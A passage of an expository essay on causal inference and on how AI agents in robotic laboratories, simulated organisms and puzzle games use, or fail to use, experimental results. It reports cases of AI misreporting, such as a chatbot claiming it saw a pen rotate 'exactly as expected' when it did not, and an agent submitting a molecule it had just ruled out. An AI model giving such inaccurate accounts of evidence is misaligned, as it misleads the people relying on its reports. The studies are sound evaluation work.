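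Asthma also distorts the apparent effect of the care. A factor that influences both an action and its outcome is called a confounder, and here asthma makes intensive care more likely and death more likely. Taking all the patients together, 4% died in intensive care and 10.1% in ordinary care, a difference of 6.1 percentage points. To remove the effect of asthma, an analyst can work out what would happen if all 10,000 patients got the same care, using the death rate for each group:

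ordinary care for everyone: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%

intensive care for everyone: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.2%

The difference is now 7.8 points, so the raw comparison had made intensive care look less useful than it was.

This adjustment corrects only for what the records contain. Doctors presumably gave ordinary care to the 100 asthmatics who looked least ill. Suppose 30% of the other 900 would have died without intensive care. Sending all 1,000 asthmatics home would then result in 290 deaths, or 29%. The original model would have predicted 6.5%, and the estimate from the table broken down by care would be 20%. No analysis of these records could reveal the 30% rate, because none of those 900 patients went without intensive care.

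A randomized trial would supply the missing figure. If a coin toss decided each asthmatic's care, the two groups would be about equally ill on average, including in ways nobody had thought to record, and the difference in deaths would reflect the care. No hospital would run this trial, because trials are for cases in which people don't know which treatment is better, and the doctors already had good reason to think that ordinary care was dangerous for these patients.

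### What watching cannot settle

Suppose two lamps are each lit half the time and always match. Lamp A might control lamp B, or B might control A. An observer can't tell which by watching, even with a perfect record of every moment, but will know after switching A on by hand a few times. B will light up every time if A controls it, but only about half the time if B controls A.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They separate three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

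- What do we expect to see? (How often do asthmatics with pneumonia die?)
- What will happen if we do something? (How many would die if we sent them all home?)
- What would have happened if we had acted differently? (Would this patient, who died at home, have survived in hospital?)

The causal hierarchy theorem states that correct answers to every question of one kind almost never determine all the answers to the next kind. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a causal system picked at random from the range of possible ones has zero probability of being an exception.

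The theorem also applies to experiments. If 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save some patients and kill an equal number of others. A trial that compares the two death rates can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show whether the drug killed a particular patient.

The theorem still allows observational data to narrow the possible effects of an action, even when the data can't settle the exact effect. In the invented hospital, 20 of the 100 asthmatics in ordinary care died, and anywhere from none to all of the other 900 might have died under the same care. Sending all 1,000 home would therefore kill between 2% and 92% of them. That range is too wide to help a hospital, but in other cases it can be narrow enough to act on. The theorem also allows a language model to learn causes by reading, because its training text includes reports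 of experiments whose findings it can repeat.

Researchers can also replace an experiment with an assumption about how the data arose. Three are common:

- The records include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. The analyst can then adjust for these factors as above, provided that some patients of every kind got each treatment.
- Some outside event changed which action people took and affected the outcome in no other way. This is called a natural experiment.
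- The records show every step by which the action affects the outcome, and no hidden cause of the action or the outcome also influences those steps. The analyst can estimate the effect of the action on the middle step and of the middle step on the outcome, and combine them.

Variation in the number of free intensive care beds can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose that on nights when the unit has free beds, 90% of asthmatics get intensive care and 6.5% die, while on nights when it is nearly full, 40% get intensive care and 14% die. The share getting intensive care falls by 50 percentage points and the death rate rises by 7.5 points, so going without intensive care raises the death rate by 7.5/0.5 = 15 points among patients whose care depended on the beds. This calculation doesn't require measuring how ill each patient was, but it fails if nights when the unit is nearly full are more dangerous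 for some other reason, such as tired staff or a worse strain of the disease.

A well-tested law can also stand in for an experiment. Le Verrier could calculate how an unseen planet would affect Uranus because Newton's law describes the pull of any mass, however it got there. In all these cases the answer depends on a premise that the records alone usually can't confirm. Le Verrier also relied on Newton's law to explain Mercury's orbit, which it doesn't fully account for, and he predicted a planet that doesn't exist.

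Confounding is also less of a danger when the records contain most of the information people acted on. The Minecraft recordings used to train Dreamer 4 showed the same screen that the players were largely responding to. In the pneumonia project, doctors could also look at the patient, so their decisions may have depended on information missing from the records.

### A mistake shared by nearly 384 experiments

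An AI system that can run a laboratory isn't limited to data from experiments other people have tried. In October 2026, Google and Molecule.one, a Polish chemistry company, asked such a system to choose its own research question. They connected Gemini 4 Argon, a Google language model, to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which directs a robotic laboratory. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the project's length as 31 days and lists the resulting preprint as *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*.

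Сизов (2026) writes in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian report on the project, that the chemists gave the system general guidance, much as a professor might advise a doctoral student. They suggested looking for new reagents (substances that bring about a reaction) and asked for a method in which every step happens in a single vessel. Within three days the system had a detailed plan to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule and so join two common building blocks of drugs with a bond between carbon atoms.

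On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to lay out 384 experiments, which the chemists then adjusted. The robots ran them two days later, and Maria analysed the results after another six days. Some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen atom was still in place. The chemists tested the products and found that this was because two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither the people nor the system had noticed beforehand.

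One experiment had worked, and it didn't contain the ingredient that caused the trouble. After running some experiments of their own, the chemists told the system to replace that ingredient and adjust other conditions. In the next batch, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In one of the last runs, the laboratory carried out the whole process in a single vessel seven times and succeeded six times.

| Stage | What the AI system did | What the chemists did |
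|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Proposed the reaction and a detailed plan | Suggested the general direction and asked for a one-vessel method |
| First 384 experiments | Laid out the experiments and analysed the results | Adjusted the plan |
| Finding the fault | – | Tested the products, identified the clash and ran experiments of their own |
| Next 96 experiments | Helped plan the new batch | Told the system which ingredient to replace |

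An experiment can reveal the effect of a condition only if that condition varies. Nearly every vessel contained the same two incompatible ingredients, so the 384 experiments mostly repeated one test of that combination and gave little information about the other conditions. If the planners had replaced one of the two ingredients in 38 vessels, a tenth of the total, and these had succeeded as often as the later batch did, about 15 would have worked and the problem would have been obvious. Mixing the two ingredients alone in one vial beforehand would have been an even simpler test, but nobody had a reason to suspect that pair.

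The second batch changed other conditions at the same time, so it is also hard to say how much of the later improvement came from the replacement. The chemists' tests of the products are better evidence for the clash than the rise in the success rate. Seven attempts are too few to establish how reliable the final method is. Six succeeded, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 42% to over 99%.

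By 1 November the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. It also reports that the reagent they used costs less than a tenth as much as the specialized alternative. Nobody has yet shown that the method is efficient on an industrial scale.

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* notes that the system also misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. Someone who had only its written argument would have good reason to distrust the plan. The reaction worked anyway, and the evidence for it is what formed in the vessels. Similarly, Le Verrier's calculation was partly mistaken but led Galle to a real planet.

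### A result the model didn't expect

Molecule.one had already worked with OpenAI on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. The reaction works poorly for primary sulfonamides, a class of compounds related to many medicines. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4, connected to Maria, suggested adding mild oxidants, including TEMPO.

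The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The first compared ten oxidants, and the second tested ideas that came from those results. Under the best conditions, the average yield (the amount of product as a share of the theoretical maximum) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions that yielded more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. These gains are useful, but most reactions still gave low yields. In the second round, a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well.

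According to Research & Development World, the preprint's explanation is that TEMPO suppresses a side reaction that destroys one of the starting materials before it can form the desired bond. OpenAI says more work is needed on the mechanism.

In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that GPT-5.4 doubted TEMPO would help much and proposed it mainly to investigate how the reaction works. Chemists already used TEMPO for that purpose in this reaction but had not considered it as a general way to raise the yield, so the published record contained little evidence about whether it would. sjastrzebski thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have ranked TEMPO too low to test.

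The value-of-information calculation implies that when tests become a hundred times cheaper, equally valuable ideas are worth testing even if they are a hundred times less likely to work. A system with a cheap laboratory can therefore misjudge which ideas are promising and still find ones that work, as long as it tests enough of them.

Testing many options brings back the optimizer's curse, since the best of ten oxidants may owe part of its lead to luck. Fresh measurements can correct for this. The second round provided some, and chemists then repeated the reaction by hand in ordinary laboratory quantities with 14 pairs of starting materials. TEMPO gave a higher yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight. If the additive made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way, 11 or more of the 14 would improve about 3% of the time. The repeats also guard against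 errors specific to the robotic laboratory, which works with tiny volumes. However, the same team that made the discovery ran them, and OpenAI says that reproduction by independent laboratories will be the stronger test.

Besides running these repeats, the chemists wrote the prompts, chose which proposals to test, prepared materials and corrected the experimental plans. Their largest correction was to rule out a common solvent, DMSO, because they feared it would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. The same kind of incompatibility spoiled most of the first batch in the Gemini project, but here the chemists anticipated it.

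### Plans that can't be carried out and predictions that fail

Some mistakes in a plan can be found without an experiment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures for making proteins without living cells. They tested about 36,000 mixtures and reported a cost reduction of about 40%. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when the team offered GPT-5 some new reagents, it tried to add so many that the mixtures called for a negative amount of water. The technicians ran those experiments anyway, in a slightly larger total volume.

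A program that checks whether every amount is zero or more would have caught this. The technicians' solution was sensible, but it changed the experiment. If a mixture should fill 10 microlitres and its other ingredients already take up 11, the calculated amount of water is minus 1 microlitre. Running the mixture at 11 microlitres makes every ingredient about 9% more dilute than the model specified. Unless the record gives the real concentrations, the model will learn to associate the result with concentrations that weren't tested.

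A workable plan can still contain wrong predictions. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an automated system that tests hypotheses on yeast made a prediction about the amino acid lysine, and the experiment gave the opposite result. An error in direction is worse than an error in size, because anyone who acts on the prediction pushes the outcome the wrong way. Running the experiment can reveal such an error fairly easily.

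### When the measurement is also in dispute

Someone still has to interpret the result of an experiment. In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Software generated recipes based on published papers, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software used X-ray measurements to assess whether the target had formed.

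To identify a material from its X-ray pattern, an analyst proposes a crystal structure, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If two structures produce similar patterns, a reasonable fit to one doesn't rule out the other. A-Lab relied on software for this analysis.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of A-Lab's claimed products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable, and judged about two thirds of the claimed successes to be known materials in which the atoms are disordered.

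The calculations had assumed that each element in a compound occupies its own set of positions in the crystal. In real materials, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Suppose the calculations predict a new compound in which metals A and B alternate, while chemists already know a version in which A and B are mixed. The two versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and their X-ray patterns can be nearly the same except for some faint extra features in the ordered one. If the analysis overlooks that these features are missing, it will identify the product as a new compound when the robots have made the known one.

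This mistake resembles Le Verrier's mistake about Mercury, because a false assumption shaped how people interpreted a real measurement. Running the robots for another 17 days would have produced more results with the same problem. People exposed the mistake in a second analysis by considering structures that the calculations had left out.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That defence is reasonable for the robotics, since the robots mixed, heated and measured the samples without people directing each step. It is weaker for the claim that the lab made new materials, because that claim depended on the analysis.

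The reported result has also changed, from 41 of 58 materials (71%) in the original paper to 36 of 57 (63%) in Sizov. In recent citations, the paper's title has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The lower count does not settle Leeman and colleagues' objection, because making a target compound and discovering a new one are separate claims.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Scientists usually have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked experts in language processing to review research proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than those of human experts.

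In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested how such ideas turned out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. The language model had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

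The random assignment matters for the same reason as in a medical trial. If the researchers had chosen their own ideas, the more able researchers might have preferred one kind, and their ability would have confounded the comparison.

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap that had favoured the model, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, the evidence for the larger fall is stronger than the evidence for the human lead.

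Part of the fall may be another case of the optimizer's curse. The system generated thousands of candidate ideas on each topic and used automatic ranking to find the best, while the human experts each wrote up one idea, so the scores of the model's ideas should drop more than the experts' scores once reviewers can judge results. Weak ideas from the model would produce the same pattern, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations. The ideas also came from a 2024 model, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about newer ones.

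The Chan–Lam project had a similar filter. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four from the top of the list to test. According to OpenAI, experiments supported three of them and disproved the fourth.

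## Whether AI systems revise their beliefs when results contradict them

An experiment corrects an AI system's false belief only if the system revises that belief. But a system shouldn't revise a belief every time a result contradicts it, because some beliefs deserve more trust than the result. Judging AI systems therefore requires knowing when they should have changed their minds, as well as how often they did.

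### How far a result should move a belief

The cart that moved its position estimate 14% of the way towards a noisy reading was following a simple rule. Let P be the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R the variance of the measurement. The fraction of the way to move is called the Kalman gain:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

If R = 1 and P = 1, the prediction and the reading are equally reliable, so K is 0.5 and the estimate moves halfway to the reading. If P = 0.01, K is about 0.01 and the estimate moves only 1% of the way. That is correct if the prediction is that accurate, but P is the system's own estimate of the prediction's accuracy, and the formula does not check it. Suppose the cart is standing still, 2 m from its predicted position. With P = 1, one reading closes half the gap on average. With P = 0.01, closing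 half the gap takes 100 readings, so if P is too low, the system corrects its error very slowly.

The gaps between readings and predictions can reveal that something is wrong. With P = 0.01 and R = 1, about three readings in a thousand should differ from the prediction by more than 3 m. If this happens much more often, either the model or the sensor is worse than the system assumes, but the gaps alone don't show which. Many navigation programs assume that the sensor has failed and discard any reading too far from the prediction, which is how one lunar lander rejected a correct altitude reading.

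Sometimes a result contradicts a well-supported belief because the equipment is faulty. In September 2011 the physicists of the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, had travelled the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to an underground laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. They put their uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so random error could not explain the result. But according to relativity, nothing with mass can reach the speed of light. Observations of a supernova in 1987 were also evidence against the result. If its neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived about four years before its light, but they arrived only a few hours before. This wasn't conclusive, because they had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos. Most physicists continued to accept relativity and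 suspected the equipment. In early 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system, and new measurements that year agreed with the speed of light.

The physicists were right to wait, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that before the experiment the chance of faster-than-light neutrinos was one in a million, and the chance of an unnoticed timing fault of this size was one in a thousand. Either would produce the reading, so a fault was still a thousand times more likely afterwards. OPERA's mistake was in R, because the stated uncertainty didn't allow for a loose cable. The physicists also kept looking for the fault, and other teams repeated the measurement. Without those checks, their confidence in relativity would have been hard to tell apart from Le Verrier's confidence in Vulcan.

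### What agents do with the results they collect

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a home experiment by the YouTuber FatherPhi. He asked several chatbots what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. They predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed them live video of himself holding the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The article argues that poor vision doesn't explain the error, since the chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand. But identifying a colour is easier than tracking movement, so a chatbot may have failed to see the result.

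In the best-known systematic study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly require following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions are in a solution or how a network of resistors is connected. Each agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

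To study the reasoning, the researchers sampled just over 600 traces, the step-by-step records of single runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, and marked how the steps were connected. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of the traces the agent collected evidence and did nothing with it, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a hypothesis because of contradicting evidence in only 26%.

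In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected that the molecule it was trying to identify contained an isopropyl group. It simulated the spectrum for that structure and got a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. It wrote that this ruled out the proposed molecule, but two messages later it submitted that molecule as its answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate. Distrusting the result was correct for OPERA, but it was a mistake here, because an isopropyl group has six methyl hydrogens however rough the simulation is.

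The headline percentages are harder to interpret than this example. According to Science News, the 68% counts every task in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so longer runs are more likely to be counted. If an agent overlooked just 5% of its results at random, 68% of runs with 22 results would contain at least one overlooked result. Some results, such as a list of files, also don't need to be used. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks with a set procedure, and was 60% on tasks that depend on testing hypotheses.

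The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing contradicted it. It is therefore not the rate at which agents change their minds when they should. The figures for each model, as percentages of its traces, help a little:

| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left some evidence unused | 81 | 77 | 35 |
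| Revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57 | 78 | 82 |

Claude left evidence unused most often, but it also revised its beliefs most often and performed best on the tasks. It tended to run more tests than the other models, so it had more results to overlook. More of its traces contain a revision after contrary evidence than an unresolved contradiction, although some may contain both. These figures are uncertain because the text of the paper's appendix gives different ones, with Claude revising after contrary evidence in 4% of traces and GPT-4o in 1%.

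Another experiment provides better evidence that agents persist in their mistakes. The researchers chose tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and started new runs from the records of old ones. When given nearly all of a failed run, new agents succeeded at most 12% of the time at identifying molecules or ions, but at least 40% of the time on a machine-learning task with a set procedure. Persisting in mistakes may not explain all of this difference, because an agent that takes over a failed ion analysis also inherits a sample that the earlier tests have partly used up.

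None of the three models was at the frontier in late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. One of the models under study also labelled the traces. Three experts who reviewed its labels on 25 traces accepted 95.7% of them, but accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently. Krishnan, one of the study's senior researchers, told Science News that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear. The traces include clear cases of this, but they also include revisions.

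### Curing a system without finding the fault

Ríos-García and colleagues could see that an agent had left a result unused, but not whether the result would have changed the right answer. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* by giving agents invented organisms to study. Each synthetic organism is a computer simulation with 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals, and three measurable traits. The researchers added one fault to each, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off. All the names are made up, so an agent can't rely on what it has read about biology.

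The agent can run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and turning on signals, to see how the three traits respond. It must then name the fault before it tries to restore the organism to health, so a successful cure can't help with the diagnosis. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half marks if it names the right gene but the wrong kind of fault.

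| Model | Diagnosis | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10 |
| No treatment | – | 15 |

Every model scored higher on cures than on diagnoses, although with only 20 organisms, each diagnosis score could be off by 10 to 25 points. This is possible because a cure can act on a later step than the original fault. If gene A is stuck on and drives gene B, and B stunts growth, then blocking B restores growth while A stays broken. Anyone who checked only the outcome would count this as a success, and the agent would keep its false belief about the cause.

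Running more experiments didn't help. Sessions with more experiments than usual for that model ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. The agents also usually had relevant results. Gogleva and colleagues call an experiment discriminating if its result depends on which of two faults is present. On the 43 organisms for which such an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions, but their diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

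That 91% is a poor measure of how well the agents chose their experiments. About 19% of the available experiments were discriminating, so an agent that picked at random would have about a 90% chance of running at least one in its first 11. Of the experiments the agents chose, 24% were discriminating. For some organisms, no single experiment ruled out all the rival explanations, so one discriminating result wasn't always enough.

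In one session, the agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the real fault would produce than to what a fault in G008 would produce, though none was decisive. After 14 more experiments, the agent blamed G008 anyway. It then ran an experiment that clearly refuted this diagnosis, with a reading of 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008. By then it couldn't change its answer, but its cure worked even though the diagnosis was wrong.

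### The missing step

To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed all seven models the records of 43 real investigations, nearly all by Opus 4.6, and varied how much help they gave. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the models.

| What the model has to work with | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the reading each predicts | 97–100 |
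| The full record, two possible faults, and the readings each predicts | 88–100 |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74 |
| The full record only | 37–77 |
| Its own investigation | 9–58 |

When given the predictions, the models found the decisive result even in a long record. Six of the seven models revised their hypothesis every time when they were told to start from the wrong one and shown a decisive result, and DeepSeek V3 did so 94% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing between two faults. The models could compare a result with a prediction, but often couldn't work out what results each fault would produce. Without knowing that, an agent can't recognize when a result contradicts its hypothesis, so it has no reason to revise it.

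This explanation fits most of the models, but not Qwen 3.5. It scored 53% when choosing between two faults and 77% when naming the fault unaided, which ought to be harder. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room to work through a network of 20 genes.

It is also unclear how well anyone could have done. Gogleva and colleagues calculated that experiments could identify the fault in 53 of their 60 organisms, but they used the true network in that calculation. An agent has to learn the network from the same 31 experiments before it can predict what a fault would do. The study compares the models with three simple programs but not with people. One program, which was given the form of the equations but not the connections between genes, systematically blocked and boosted every gene. It predicted 93% of new readings correctly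 but diagnosed only 10% of the faults.

In the same study, agents that had tested the faulty gene or signal in both directions, up and down, diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had tested it in one direction. Testing in both directions isn't enough by itself, since the program that failed had tested everything that way. The difference more likely arose because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge.

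The models also made the opposite error of revising their beliefs without good reason. In some tests, the results couldn't distinguish between the two faults because their predictions differed by less than the noise. The models recognized this only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the result. When they started with a hypothesis, they abandoned it without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model.

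Bayes' rule shows that a result is weak evidence when two explanations predict nearly the same reading. Suppose an agent is deciding between two faults that are equally likely at first, readings have a typical error of 0.05, and the reading exactly matches one fault's prediction. If the other fault's prediction is 0.14 away, the matching fault becomes about 98% likely. If it is 0.03 away, the matching fault is only about 54% likely, so the agent should hardly change its belief. A model that just picks the fault with the closer prediction treats both results as equally strong evidence. Training a system simply to revise more often would make it overreact even more to weak evidence.

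### Making an agent write down its beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a remedy called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It gives the agent a permanent register of its hypotheses and some rules for changing them:

1. The agent enters a hypothesis, the probability it gives it, and its reasons.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result. For a calculation or an analysis, it must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the register records the result but leaves the probability unchanged.
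3. The agent states a new probability and explains the change.
4. It may declare the hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or refuted once it falls to 0.2. It can also refine the hypothesis, merge it with others, or shelve it with a reason.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave a GPT-5.5 agent three questions about a program that estimates the energy of materials. The agent had to find out which crystal structure the program favours for each compound in a family, and why. Some of its beliefs changed a lot. On one question, the agent gave a standard textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of the final answer. For each question, the agent also checked its final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined,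 a test that a false rule could have failed.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared the protocol with an agent that made and revised plans but had no register, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The comparison is weak because one agent had a tool for updating beliefs, with every use counted, while the other would have had to update them unprompted in its notes. It shows that the protocol makes agents record their revisions, but not that it makes their conclusions more accurate.

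The agent also assigns the probabilities itself and judges whether a result is valid. No hypothesis that began above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been confident only when confidence was justified, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses formed by merging others started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. That is suspicious, because a claim that combines several others can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Four independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have only a 66% chance of all being true. BLACKSWAN's rule of looking for evidence against an action could be useful for testing the hypotheses the agent is surest of.

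How well the protocol works also depends on the model. The agent settled every hypothesis in its runs on the first question when it used GPT-5.5, but in one run with GPT-4.1 it proposed three hypotheses, carried out calculations and never attached the results to any of them.

### Learning games without instructions

A test called ARC-AGI-3 seems to contradict all this. It consists of simple turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal, so it can learn them only by acting and watching what happens. Each game has several levels. Later levels keep the same mechanics but add new objects and constraints, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. The player therefore has to keep what it has learned and correct it when something new appears. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a measure of how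 efficiently a system explores, builds a model, infers the goal and plans.

*Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where the human figure comes from people playing for the first time. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and unfinished levels score zero. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline would score 25%, and one that needed ten times as many would score 1%.

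When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Opus 4.6. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on a review of 160 of their games, reports that the models sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis or held on to a wrong one. They could understand what a single action did and still misunderstand the game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a case in which Opus 4.7 finished a level by chance and took this as confirmation of a false theory.

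By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory management. With that memory management and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

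Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code that recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate trial, ARC Prize also let it write programs. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat when it met guards, and later added moving patrols to the program. People can read these revisions to its beliefs in the code. Astra also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw.

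### How much depends on memory and tools

The two Astra scores differ because of what the model could remember. With the standard harness, it kept only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's version also preserved the model's private reasoning between actions and summarized the history when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two changes raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the explanation makes sense, because an agent that can't recall why it adopted a rule will struggle to tell which of its assumptions a surprising result contradicts.

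TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's didn't. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain in about two months. Better memory also can't explain the whole gain, since Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings.

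*Twin* (2026) reports an even larger effect of the surrounding software. A leading model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% with ordinary coding tools. It scored 93.3% when the tools also made it write a model of the game as a program and check that model. Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that an agent's surrounding software accounts for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, but they compared just two simple designs, so their finding doesn't apply to software that makes an agent build and test a model.

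Gogleva and colleagues found that their models could compare predictions with results but struggled to derive the predictions. *Twin* offers a possible solution, which is for the agent to write each hypothesis as a program and run it to get the prediction. The agent still has to write the correct program, which is probably easier for a small game than for a network of genes.

Researchers disagree about why the ARC-AGI-3 games were so hard at first. *Twin* says that neither knowledge nor perception was the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that perception was at least part of it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of five public games when they were rewritten as text, as closely as possible. *DiG-bench* also describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as conceptually simpler than its own, with less need for experiments. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from reading the grid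 better, which has little to do with revising beliefs.

### Comparing the games with the laboratory tasks

Opus 4.6, the strongest model that Gogleva and colleagues tested, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored so much higher on the same games that the older studies are a poor guide to what it would do in a laboratory. Those studies do show that models which complete many scientific tasks can still fail to use their own results. Astra's games show that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules by acting and correct its understanding as it goes, so the earlier failures aren't a permanent limit on such systems.

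The games are an easier test, though. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed, and it does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. If an action has the same effect every time and the player can see the result exactly, R is zero and K is 1, so one failed prediction is enough to reject a rule. Laboratory readings contain noise, and an agent has to decide whether an unexpected reading reflects the system it is studying or an equipment fault such as a loose cable. Game scores don't measure that skill, which the models lacked when they revised their hypotheses based on uninformative results.

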